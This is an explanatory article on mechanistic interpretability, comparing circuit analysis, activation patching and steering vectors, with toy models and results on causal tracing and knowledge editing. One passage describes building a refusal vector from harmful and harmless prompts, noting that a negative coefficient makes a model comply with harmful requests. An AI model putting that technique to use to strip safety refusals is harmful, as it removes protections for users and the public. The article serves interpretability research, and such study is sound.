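# Steering as a check on circuit analyses of language models

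## What do circuit analysis and activation steering each measure?

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine and alter the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. One method, circuit analysis, looks for a small set of a language model's parts, and the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. Another, activation steering, changes behaviour directly. An experimenter adds a vector to the model's internal state while it runs, which can make the model more likely to refuse a request, for example.

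Both methods intervene on the same internal state, so results from one seem relevant to the other. If a circuit produces a behaviour, steering that behaviour should presumably work through the circuit. If it doesn't, that seems to be evidence that the circuit analysis missed something. How far that inference holds depends on what each method measures.

### The model as a graph

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, made up of several attention heads, followed by an MLP block, a small conventional network that processes each token position on its own. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in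 *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, and leaving out the normalisation steps, layer $l$ does this:

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + h^l_{\text{attn}}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + h^l_{\text{mlp}}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

The running total $x$ is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus everything the earlier blocks wrote. Whatever a block writes stays there unless a later block cancels it. After the last block, a final matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

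Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. A head computes which earlier tokens to draw on (its attention pattern) and, separately, what to copy from them. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so it makes sense to talk about a single head's contribution.

Because all the parts communicate through one sum, researchers can draw the model as a graph. The nodes are heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that reads its output. These graphs are dense. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) counted 8,790 edges in Gemma 2 2B and 195,865 in Qwen 3 8B, counting only from the layer at which they steered. A circuit is a subgraph that, according to the analyst, produces a given behaviour.

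### Activation patching

The main tool for finding a circuit is activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one activation with the saved one, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Both prompts are English statements of fact about a landmark, so the patch can only reveal components that deal with *which* landmark it is. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead reveal where the model represents the language of the prompt. The choice of prompts therefore determines which components patching can reveal, and a component that treats both prompts alike won't show up,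 however much the behaviour depends on it.

Patching copies activations between a run on a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a run on a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version. Noising tests whether a component is necessary by copying its corrupted activations into the clean run and checking whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient by copying its clean activations into the corrupted run and checking whether the behaviour returns.

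Noising and denoising the same component can give different results. Suppose a component C produces the behaviour only when both A and B feed it the right signal. Noising any of the three breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B is still corrupted. If instead either A or B is enough for C, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect, because the other still works. An analyst who only noised components one at a time would conclude that neither A nor B mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that redundant heads in real transformers behave much like this.

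Tests of sufficiency can also mislead. A clean activation from late in the model already includes the effects of earlier clean components, so restoring it can bring back the behaviour even when the computation of interest happened earlier.

Circuit analyses usually measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, such as Rome minus Paris. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends it partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer. It is also unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally, and it is close to linear in the residual stream, so partial contributions stay visible. Probabilities are less suitable. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where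 it started. The logit difference can still mislead, because a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, and a patch that merely damages the model will shrink that lead and look like a partial recovery.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the standard historical example. It studied GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, which was already tiny by 2022 standards. The task is to supply the next word after an opening like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which here is the indirect object, Mary. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

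The researchers worked backwards from the logits with path patching, a variant of activation patching in which the change reaches only chosen downstream components. They ended up with 26 heads. In the example, the computation goes roughly like this:

1. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, with help from previous token heads, supply the same signal by a different mechanism.
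2. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the attention of the next group away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the name that remains, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Negative name mover heads oppose the ordinary name movers and lower the model's confidence. Backup name mover heads take over if the ordinary ones fail.

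This account leaves out the MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues left them running in all their main experiments, and when they knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The circuit is therefore a claim about attention heads in a model with working MLPs.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues removed the heads outside it and checked whether the rest could still perform the task. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over sentences built on the same template but with three unrelated names. That average keeps what the sentences have in common (the grammar and the fact that a name comes next) but loses the information about which name to pick. They had also tried setting outputs to zero, but the results were noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average value. With only the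 circuit left active, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

This is a measurement of faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that remains when only the circuit is active. Many later papers express it as a ratio with an explicit baseline. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, write it as

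$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $M$ the full model, $C$ the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\emptyset$ the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing beyond the fully ablated model. A score of 1 means that it matches the full model's logit difference. If the fully ablated model favours neither answer, this reduces to the plain percentage that gave 87%. Scores above 1 are possible too, for instance when a circuit leaves out the components that push against the right answer.

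A high score does not show that the analysts found everything. Imagine a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough. Each is perfectly faithful alone, and an account that names only one has missed half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness: for any set of components $K$ inside the circuit, removing $K$ from the circuit and removing $K$ from the full model should leave similar performance. Writing $F$ for the average logit difference,

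$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every $K$. In the two-circuit example, let $K$ be the whole of the circuit that the analysts found. Removing it from the circuit leaves nothing, while the full model carries on with the other copy, and the gap exposes the omission.

Nobody can check every $K$, because the number of subsets grows exponentially. The indirect-object circuit did well when the researchers chose $K$ at random or removed one class of heads at a time, but when they searched for the worst case, they found sets with a gap as large as 3.09, most of the original 3.56. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, yet even random choices of $K$ showed it to be incomplete. Completeness is the relevant criterion for checking circuits against steering, because a faithful circuit can coexist with a second route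 that nobody has described.

Minimality tests whether a circuit contains unnecessary components. For each component $v$, there must be some set $K$ of other components in the circuit such that, after $K$ is removed, also removing $v$ noticeably changes the logit difference. All 26 heads passed, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The 87% score also depends on how the test is run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-ran it with small changes. They ablated edges instead of whole heads, substituted values from one other sentence instead of an average, or ablated at every token position. Depending on the combination, the score could rise above 100% or fall below 0%. The version they thought best matched the original hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median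 score well above 100%. Even with the method held fixed, scores varied enormously between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, instead of only those the discovery method selected, can inflate the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

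A circuit is defined only for a given set of inputs and a given ablation, so even careful measurements can disagree about which components belong to it. Miller and colleagues studied a toy transformer whose algorithm they knew exactly, because a compiler had built it from a program. One of its edges carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing that edge's value with its value on another input therefore changes nothing, which implies that the edge is not part of the circuit. But setting the value to zero removes the position information from the model, which implies that the edge is part of the circuit.

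### Steering vectors

Steering skips the search for components. At some layer, the experimenter replaces the residual stream $h$ with

$$h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and the coefficient $\alpha$ sets its strength. An early version, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), took $v$ from a single pair of opposed prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, by subtracting one set of activations from the other. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) uses a difference of means, and this has become a common recipe. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, built a refusal vector from harmful and harmless instructions, with 128 training prompts of each sort:

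$$v = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harm}}} h(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{q \in D_{\text{safe}}} h(q)$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes the model refuse harmless requests, and a negative $\alpha$ makes it comply with harmful ones. Other methods find $v$ by optimisation instead of averaging.

The experimenter chooses the layer, the token positions and $\alpha$, and these choices vary a lot between studies. Cheng and colleagues compared candidate vectors and kept the best, which came from layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 12 in Llama 3.2 3B. They then added the vector at every position in the prompt and the generated text. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) added theirs at one position, just before the answer, about three quarters of the way through the layers and with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.8. When researchers pick a layer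 because steering works well there, they learn where adding a vector is effective, but not where the model normally does the computation.

Successful steering also doesn't show what the vector controls. Gao and colleagues built vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then shuffled the letters, so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", and applied the same vectors. If the vectors had captured the judgments, their effect should have followed the meanings to the new letters. Instead, the average shift towards the old target letter was 3.00 (in log-likelihood), while the shift towards the intended meaning was −0.33. On another dataset of moral judgments, the effect did follow the meaning. But most evaluations use only the original lettering, where a vector that controls the letter would get exactly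 the same score as one that controls the judgment.

### Ordinary inputs and pushed states

Circuit analysis and activation steering use some of the same operations. Zhang and colleagues note that ablation and patching are the same operations whether the aim is to diagnose a model or to control it. The two methods differ in the states their interventions create and in the claims people base on them.

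Patching from another prompt sets a component to a value that it would take on some real input, as Mueller and colleagues stress, though no input may produce that value in combination with the rest of the unpatched model. The result supports a claim only about the prompts in the experiment, as Heimersheim and Nanda explicitly note. A circuit claim therefore describes what the model does on a certain family of ordinary inputs.

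Activation steering measures how a model responds when the experimenter adds the same averaged vector $v$ to its activation $h$ on every prompt, at a strength $\alpha$ chosen to produce an effect. Some text might put the model into the resulting state, $h + \alpha v$, but the method doesn't guarantee this. Every later component receives the altered stream, including any that play no part in the behaviour on ordinary inputs.

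Both kinds of claim can be true at once. In the sentence about Mary and John, the logit difference between the two names corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, apart from a normalisation step. Subtracting enough of that direction after the last layer makes GPT-2 small output "John", while all 26 heads do exactly what they did before. This intervention is a bypass, meaning that it changes the behaviour without acting through the circuit said to produce it. It gives no reason to doubt Wang and colleagues' account of how the model produces "Mary".

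## When does an intervention elsewhere contradict a circuit?

The vector that changes the answer from "Mary" to "John" is added after all the heads have run, so the heads could not have made it fail. A vector added before the heads is a stronger test. If an experimenter held the heads' outputs at their original values and the answer still changed, the change must have reached the output along a path that Wang and colleagues left out. Whether such a path contradicts their account depends on what they claimed, because the word "circuit" is used for several different claims.

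### Four claims

A paper that presents a circuit may claim that the circuit's components are necessary for the behaviour, that they are sufficient for it, that they are the only route from the input to the behaviour, or that they are the route the model uses on ordinary inputs. The usual evidence doesn't establish all four claims. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for several results: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should hold on new examples. A circuit that passes all of these tests may still leave out a route that is inactive on the test prompts or too weak to sustain the behaviour alone.

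A vector added upstream counts against the necessity of a circuit's components if it produces the behaviour while those components stay frozen at their unsteered values, because the behaviour then appears without any response from them. But noising shows necessity only for the prompts in the experiment, so the vector should resemble a difference between those prompts. A much larger vector shows only that the components are unnecessary in some internal state, which few researchers would deny.

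A bypass is not evidence against sufficiency, because a circuit can be sufficient even if another route is too. Testing sufficiency requires the reverse experiment, which freezes everything *outside* the circuit so that the vector acts only through it. If the vector produces the behaviour in the intact model but not in this test, the circuit may not be sufficient. But the vector has to supply the input that the circuit normally reads, since a vector that the circuit's heads can't read will fail the test even if the circuit is sufficient.

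The claim that a circuit is the only route is the easiest to contradict, because any effect that remains while the circuit is frozen must have taken another route. It could be a parallel route, which carries part of the behaviour on ordinary inputs alongside the circuit. It could also be a backup route, which is inactive on ordinary inputs and takes over when the main route is damaged (and freezing a component can amount to damage), or a dormant route, which ordinary inputs never activate but an unnatural internal state can. Any of these refutes a claim about everything the model could do, but only a parallel route refutes a claim about undamaged runs on ordinary inputs.

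Philosophers distinguish two kinds of redundant causation. In overdetermination, an effect has several causes, each sufficient alone. In preemption, one cause acts and keeps another from acting. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) classes the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit as a case of preemption, and argues that interventions on individual components systematically miss redundant causes of both kinds because the effect still occurs. It also suggests that models contain a lot of redundancy, since researchers can often prune a model or distil it into a smaller one without losing much performance.

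Most readers probably take a circuit diagram to mean that the circuit is the route used on ordinary inputs, and this is the hardest claim to contradict by steering. The vector has to match a difference that real inputs produce at that site, the backup routes have to stay inactive, and most of the effect has to remain when the circuit is frozen. If only a quarter remains, the account is incomplete but has still identified the main route. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, distinguish what a successful direction can make the network do from what the network itself does at that site, which is tested by copying the whole state from another run. They studied directions that replace part of a state with its value from another run, and did not test added vectors. In their experiments, learned directions sometimes changed the answer at sites where copying the whole state had no significant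 effect.

### Before or after the circuit

Steering downstream of a circuit should work even if the circuit analysis is correct, because the vector can override the result that the circuit has already written. For example, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined a vector trained to improve the reasoning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector was added at the penultimate layer, so only one block remained between it and the output. It acted partly on the final matrix that produces the logits and partly through that block's MLP, and largely bypassed attention. A vector trained for the point after the block's attention did equally well, with a mean accuracy of 38.8%. Attention in all the earlier layers has already run by the time the vector enters, so these results don't show that the model does mathematics without attention.

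Freezing components that come before the steering site can't change the result of a single next-token prediction, because those components already have their unsteered values. When the model writes a longer text, the vector can change early tokens and so affect even the first layers at later positions. Circuits usually span many layers, so a steering site may lie after some components and before others. In the indirect-object circuit, a vector added just after the S-inhibition heads can still act through the name movers, but not through the earlier heads that detect the repeated name.

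Steering upstream of a circuit is also uninformative if the circuit can still respond, because the vector may be acting through it. The informative experiment steers upstream with the circuit frozen, meaning that the whole output of each component is held fixed. Fixing only a head's attention patterns would still let it copy something different from the same tokens, and Cheng and colleagues found that refusal vectors affect attention heads mainly through what the heads copy.

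### Complete and partial cuts

Some sites lie on every path from the input to the output, and an intervention there can't show where a behaviour happens. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such a site a complete cut. All the token positions of one layer form a complete cut, because everything later in the model depends on the input only through them. The last block's output at the last position is another, since the model's next-token prediction is computed from it. A partial cut covers only some of the positions in a layer, such as those of a single word, and leaves other paths open.

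Suppose that a model runs on a base input $x_b$ and a source input $x_s$ of the same length, with their positions aligned. Let $z$ be the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer, which for two single tokens is just their logit difference. The total effect $T$ is how far $z$ moves when the whole input changes. Whole-state patching at a complete cut copies all of the source's states there into the base run, and its effect $G$ is always the same:

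$$G = z(x_s) - z(x_b) = T$$

Setting every state at a complete cut to its value in the source run recovers 100% of the effect, because the rest of the computation depends only on those states and on things that both runs share, such as the weights. This is true at every layer, including any that contribute nothing to the behaviour, so full recovery at a complete cut doesn't show where the model computes the behaviour.

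Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate partial cuts with a film review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", and a version with the opposite sentiment that changes only the adjective and the verb. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching all of layer 2 gives exactly $T$, while patching either changed word alone gives about half of it, because the other word still carries its old sentiment. By layer 10, patching the verb alone gives only 0.09 $T$, since the network has been moving the sentiment towards the last word. These partial results are evidence about location because they could have come out differently. They can also exceed $T$, because a run that mixes states from two inputs can move further than either input would move it. In Pythia-410m, patching the adjective and verb together restored about 120% of $T$ at two layers.

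Adding a vector at every position of a layer, as Cheng and colleagues did for refusal, also acts on a complete cut. The vector doesn't copy another run's states, so its effect need not equal $T$. But for any answer the model gives to a prompt of the same length, some setting of that layer will produce that answer. A fixed vector that works across many prompts is still interesting because it gives some evidence about how the layer represents the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the layer computes the behaviour.

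### The mediated fraction

With an upstream vector and a frozen circuit, the experimenter can measure how much of the steering effect goes through the circuit. This takes three runs: one unsteered, one steered, and one steered with the circuit's components held at their values from the unsteered run. If $\Delta_{\text{intact}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{frozen}}$ are the changes in output that steering causes in the last two, then

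$$\text{mediated fraction} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{intact}} - \Delta_{\text{frozen}}}{\Delta_{\text{intact}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the effect disappears when the circuit is frozen, and a value of 0 means that freezing the circuit doesn't change the effect.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) used this ratio on Gemma 3 4B in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They trained versions of the model to ignore misleading suggestions in a prompt, and used the average change in activations from this training as a steering vector. They added the vector to the original model, recorded how far it shifted the residual stream at a later layer, then ran the model again and subtracted that shift. This removed nearly all of the steering effect for vectors from all four training methods they compared, and they concluded that the residual stream transmits the effect. But they worked at the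 final prompt token, where the model produces its answer, and a vector added at that token alone can affect the answer only through the later residual stream at the same position. Subtracting the shift therefore blocks the only path, so the mediated fraction would be near 1 whichever components were involved.

Medical researchers use similar ratios. *Previous antiretroviral drug use compromises standard first-line HIV therapy* estimated how much of the effect of earlier drug use on later treatment failure runs through drug resistance. It distinguished this share, the proportion mediated, from the proportion eliminated, which is the share that would disappear if every patient had the same fixed level of resistance. In a language model, freezing a component at its own unsteered value on each prompt corresponds to the proportion mediated, and setting it to one constant for all prompts corresponds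 to the proportion eliminated. Medical estimates of the proportion mediated rest on assumptions that are hard to verify, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the earlier drugs, whereas an experimenter can run a model both with and without steering.

Some of the statistical problems carry over, however. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of medical studies, warns that the proportion mediated can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and that it can look impressive when the total effect is trivial. In a language model, a circuit may include components that oppose the behaviour, as the negative name movers do. Freezing only those could make steering more effective and the mediated fraction negative. To avoid dividing by a very small effect, Gautam and colleagues treated a result as reliable only if steering moved the answer margin by at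 least 2.

### A model with four routes

The mediated fraction also depends on what else the experimenter freezes and how hard the vector pushes. A toy model makes this easy to calculate. Let $u$ be an upstream state that is always 0 or 1 on real inputs, let $y$ be the strength of some behaviour, and let ReLU return its argument if positive and 0 otherwise:

$$B = u, \quad E = u, \quad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(u - B), \quad D = \mathrm{ReLU}(u - 1.5)$$

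$$y = 3B + E + 2C + 4D$$

An analyst has found $B$ and calls it the circuit. $E$ is a parallel route. $C$ is a backup that activates only when $B$ falls short of $u$. $D$ is dormant because it activates only when $u$ exceeds 1.5, which never happens on real inputs.

When $u$ goes from 0 to 1, $B$ adds 3 to the output and $E$ adds 1. $C$ and $D$ stay at 0, so $y$ rises from 0 to 4. With everything except $B$ held at 0, $y$ reaches 3, which gives the circuit a faithfulness of 3/4, or 0.75. Now start from $u = 0$ and steer $u$ directly:

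| Push on $u$ | Frozen at 0 | From $B$ | From $E$ | From $C$ | From $D$ | $y$ | Mediated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | nothing | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | |
| +1 | $B$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 |
| +1 | $B$ and $C$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| +3 | nothing | 9 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 18 | |
| +3 | $B$ and $C$ | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0.50 |

With only $B$ frozen, a push of +1 still produces $y = 3$, so the mediated fraction is $(4 - 3)/4 = 0.25$. On real inputs, three quarters of the effect goes through the circuit, not the one quarter that this fraction implies. Freezing $B$ at 0 while $u$ is 1 creates a mismatch that never occurs on real inputs. The mismatch activates $C$, which restores 2 of the 3 units lost by freezing $B$.

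Holding $C$ at 0 as well removes this response. It doesn't remove any of steering's normal effect, because $C$ is also 0 when the intact model is steered. Only the 1 unit that travels through $E$ remains, so the mediated fraction is $(4 - 1)/4 = 0.75$, which now matches the faithfulness score.

A push of +3 is three times the natural scale, since real inputs never change $u$ by more than 1. With $B$ and $C$ frozen, it produces $y = 9$, more than twice what the intact model reaches on any real input. $E$ supplies only 3 of the 9. The other 6 come from $D$, which plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour, so the large effect does not show that the frozen circuit hardly matters. The mediated fraction falls to $(18 - 9)/18 = 0.50$ even though the model has not changed.

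Even a push of natural size can activate $D$, depending on the starting value of $u$. If $u$ is already 1, adding 1 takes it to 2, and $y$ rises by 6, of which $D$ supplies 2. This could easily happen, because researchers usually add steering vectors to every prompt, including prompts that already produce the behaviour.

The value at which $B$ is frozen matters too. Suppose the experimenter holds it at 1 in both the unsteered and the steered run. $C$ then never activates, steering from 0 to 1 raises $y$ from 3 to 4, and the share removed is 0.75 even though the experimenter never intervenes on $C$. Backup routes make the treatment and the mediator interact. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, when the two interact, the effect that remains after fixing the mediator depends on the value at which it is fixed, and subtracting that effect from the total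 no longer has a clear causal meaning.

$B$ is the main route on ordinary inputs, and no result in the table contradicts that claim. The other three claims are false. $B$ is not strictly necessary, since $y$ still reaches 3 without it, and it is neither fully sufficient nor the only route.

Real experiments can be closer to the push of +3. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used steering vectors much larger than the models' natural activation changes. In a Llama model, the vector for the target task had an effect of 0.824 on a normalised scale, while the effects of four other directions of equal length ranged from −0.316 to 0.085, so direction mattered. But in a Qwen model, three comparison directions had larger effects (0.612 to 0.665) than the task's own vector (0.544), and only a random direction had a much smaller one (0.175). An effect that so many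 directions can produce is weak evidence about the route the Qwen model takes when a prompt sets the task.

### What adding a signal reveals

If steering is so easy to misread, it may seem safer to rely on ablation. But ablation gives a poor picture of the toy model as well. The table below compares setting each component to 0 when $u = 1$ with adding 1 to each component when $u = 0$:

| Component | Contribution to $y$ when $u = 1$ | Drop in $y$ when set to 0 | Rise in $y$ when 1 is added |
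|---|---|---|---|
| $B$ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| $E$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $C$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $D$ | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Ablation makes $B$ and $E$ look equally important, because $C$ compensates for most of the loss of $B$. It also gives no sign that $C$ exists. Patching $C$ between the two inputs wouldn't reveal it either, since $C$ is 0 on both. Adding a signal to each component recovers the correct weights for $B$ and $E$ and reveals $C$ as the backup.

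*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a related case, the OR gate, in which two paths are both active and either alone would be enough. Most methods for discovering circuits rely on noising, which can't fully recover an OR gate. Most also look for a small circuit, and the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness keeps only one input to each OR gate, because a second would add to its size without improving its score. A circuit found in this way will therefore tend to leave out redundant paths even when the method works perfectly. If an upstream vector then bypasses the frozen circuit through one of those paths, it reveals an omission that the method made likely.

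Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, chose steering over ablation because, in a preliminary check, ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. They were studying how Gemma 3 4B represents the assistant and the characters it plays, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the residual stream into many features. They suggest that several features may contribute to the same behaviour, so that removing one leaves the others in place. The model may also hold the same information at several tokens, so that it can rebuild at one position what was removed at another. Steering adds to the signal instead of removing part of it, so neither kind of redundancy masks the effect.

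The last row of the table shows the disadvantage. $D$ has the largest effect when the experimenter adds a signal, but no real input uses it. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that steering pushes the model outside its normal states, and they interpret only the direction and consistency of an effect, not how it grows with the coefficient. They also tried 50 random directions at each of three layers, scaled to match the features' peak activations. At the three layers, 36, 30 and 20 of these passed the consistency test used for the real features. Their effects were mostly incoherent, though, and none made a role-played character act like an AI assistant, which some of the real features did.

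## Is a behaviour easiest to change at the layer where it was located?

If patching traces a behaviour to certain layers, it seems reasonable to expect those layers to be the best place to change it. Some researchers have relied on this assumption to choose where to intervene, and others have taken a successful intervention at the located site as confirmation that they located the behaviour correctly. Work on how models recall facts was the first to examine the assumption closely.

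### Tracing and editing facts

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which here cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter then restores activations from a run without noise, a few at a time, and records how much of the probability returns. On average, the MLP blocks with the largest effect were in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues also built an editing method, ROME, which rewrites part of one MLP's weights so that the model gives a different answer. Unlike a steering vector, an edit is permanent, but both change the residual stream after a chosen layer.

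Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing only after averaging over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the two also agree for individual facts. If tracing places one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 17, is the first easier to edit at layer 5? They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could complete correctly. They replaced each with a false answer by editing one layer at a time, at nine different layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

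$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In a regression over all facts and layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score. The tracing effect explained 1.6% on its own, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

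These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the poor results at the last layer. But tracing also added little when there was more variation to explain. When Hase and colleagues scored the edits on paraphrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. Across the four editing methods and five editing tasks they tried, which included erasing a fact and strengthening one, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance in the rewrite score. The largest gain came from a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the *true* answer despite noise on the subject.

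The results barely changed when the researchers repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. They ran this check because most facts might be spread over so many layers that any edited layer would hold part of the fact.

Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing and editing answer different questions, namely where the model carries a piece of information and where an intervention can best change its output. A poor match between the two doesn't make the tracing result wrong. They also credit tracing with identifying a useful token position, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than at other tokens.

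When researchers confirm a location by intervening there, a successful edit doesn't show that the edit would have failed at other layers, or that edits work better where the tracing effect is stronger.

### How a correct location can fail to predict success

Suppose that in a 28-layer model, the MLP in layer 5 writes the answer into the residual stream and no later layer alters it. Restoring that MLP's output brings the answer back, and restoring any other MLP's output has no effect, so tracing gives a single sharp peak at layer 5. Now suppose an edit makes the MLP in layer 12 add a vector that cancels the old answer and writes a new one. The stream keeps whatever the layers add to it, so the same edit would work equally well in layer 20, even though tracing correctly found that the model produces the answer in layer 5.

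Hase and colleagues explain their results similarly, suggesting that many layers *could* store a fact and that some of them happen to do so. But they note that swapping a transformer's layers usually ruins the model, so the depth at which information enters ought to matter. The example avoids this difficulty only by assuming that later layers don't change the answer.

The located layer is also approximate. Restoring a single MLP usually has little effect, so researchers restore a window of neighbouring layers together. With a window of ten, the result reported for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, but the result for layer 1 comes only from restoring layers 1 to 5, because there are no earlier layers. Hase and colleagues point out that this favours layer 5 over earlier layers. Some disagreement about the best layer may therefore come from the width of the window.

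A later study, Park and Jo's *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), found that causal tracing predicted where edits would succeed much better in one model than in another. The two models, LLaDA and Dream, start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. Park and Jo located factual recall in each model by causal tracing, by a gradient-based estimate and by setting MLP outputs to zero. The other two methods agreed closely with tracing, with rank correlations across layers between 0.90 and 0.98. They then moved a four-layer editing window through each model and measured how often the edits succeeded. Editing success correlated with tracing at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

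All three methods agreed on the location for Dream, so uncertainty about the location doesn't explain its low figure. The tracing effect declined after the early and middle layers, while editing kept working well over a much wider range of layers, roughly as in the example above.

The high figure for LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues either. Park and Jo compared averages for each group of layers, and the tracing and editing averages came from different sets of facts. Their result means the layers most involved in recall were, on average, the best ones to edit. It doesn't show that tracing an individual fact would reveal the best layer for editing that fact. Neighbouring groups also share most of their layers, which smooths both curves and makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

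The best token position to edit can also differ from the one located by tracing. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, tracing effects were strongest at the first token of the subject, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token.

### Where a probe reads best

Many researchers choose a steering layer with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a concept from the activations at one layer. This is a weaker kind of localisation than patching, because a probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept but not that the model uses it.

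Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared probing with steering in three models that accept text, audio and images. They trained probes to recognise five emotions, and they built steering vectors from the difference between emotional and neutral inputs. To measure steering, they added a vector at one layer at a time and used a separate classifier to judge the emotion of the text that the model wrote. Layer numbers start from 0, so layer 27 is the last one in the Qwen model:

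| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Correlation between the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

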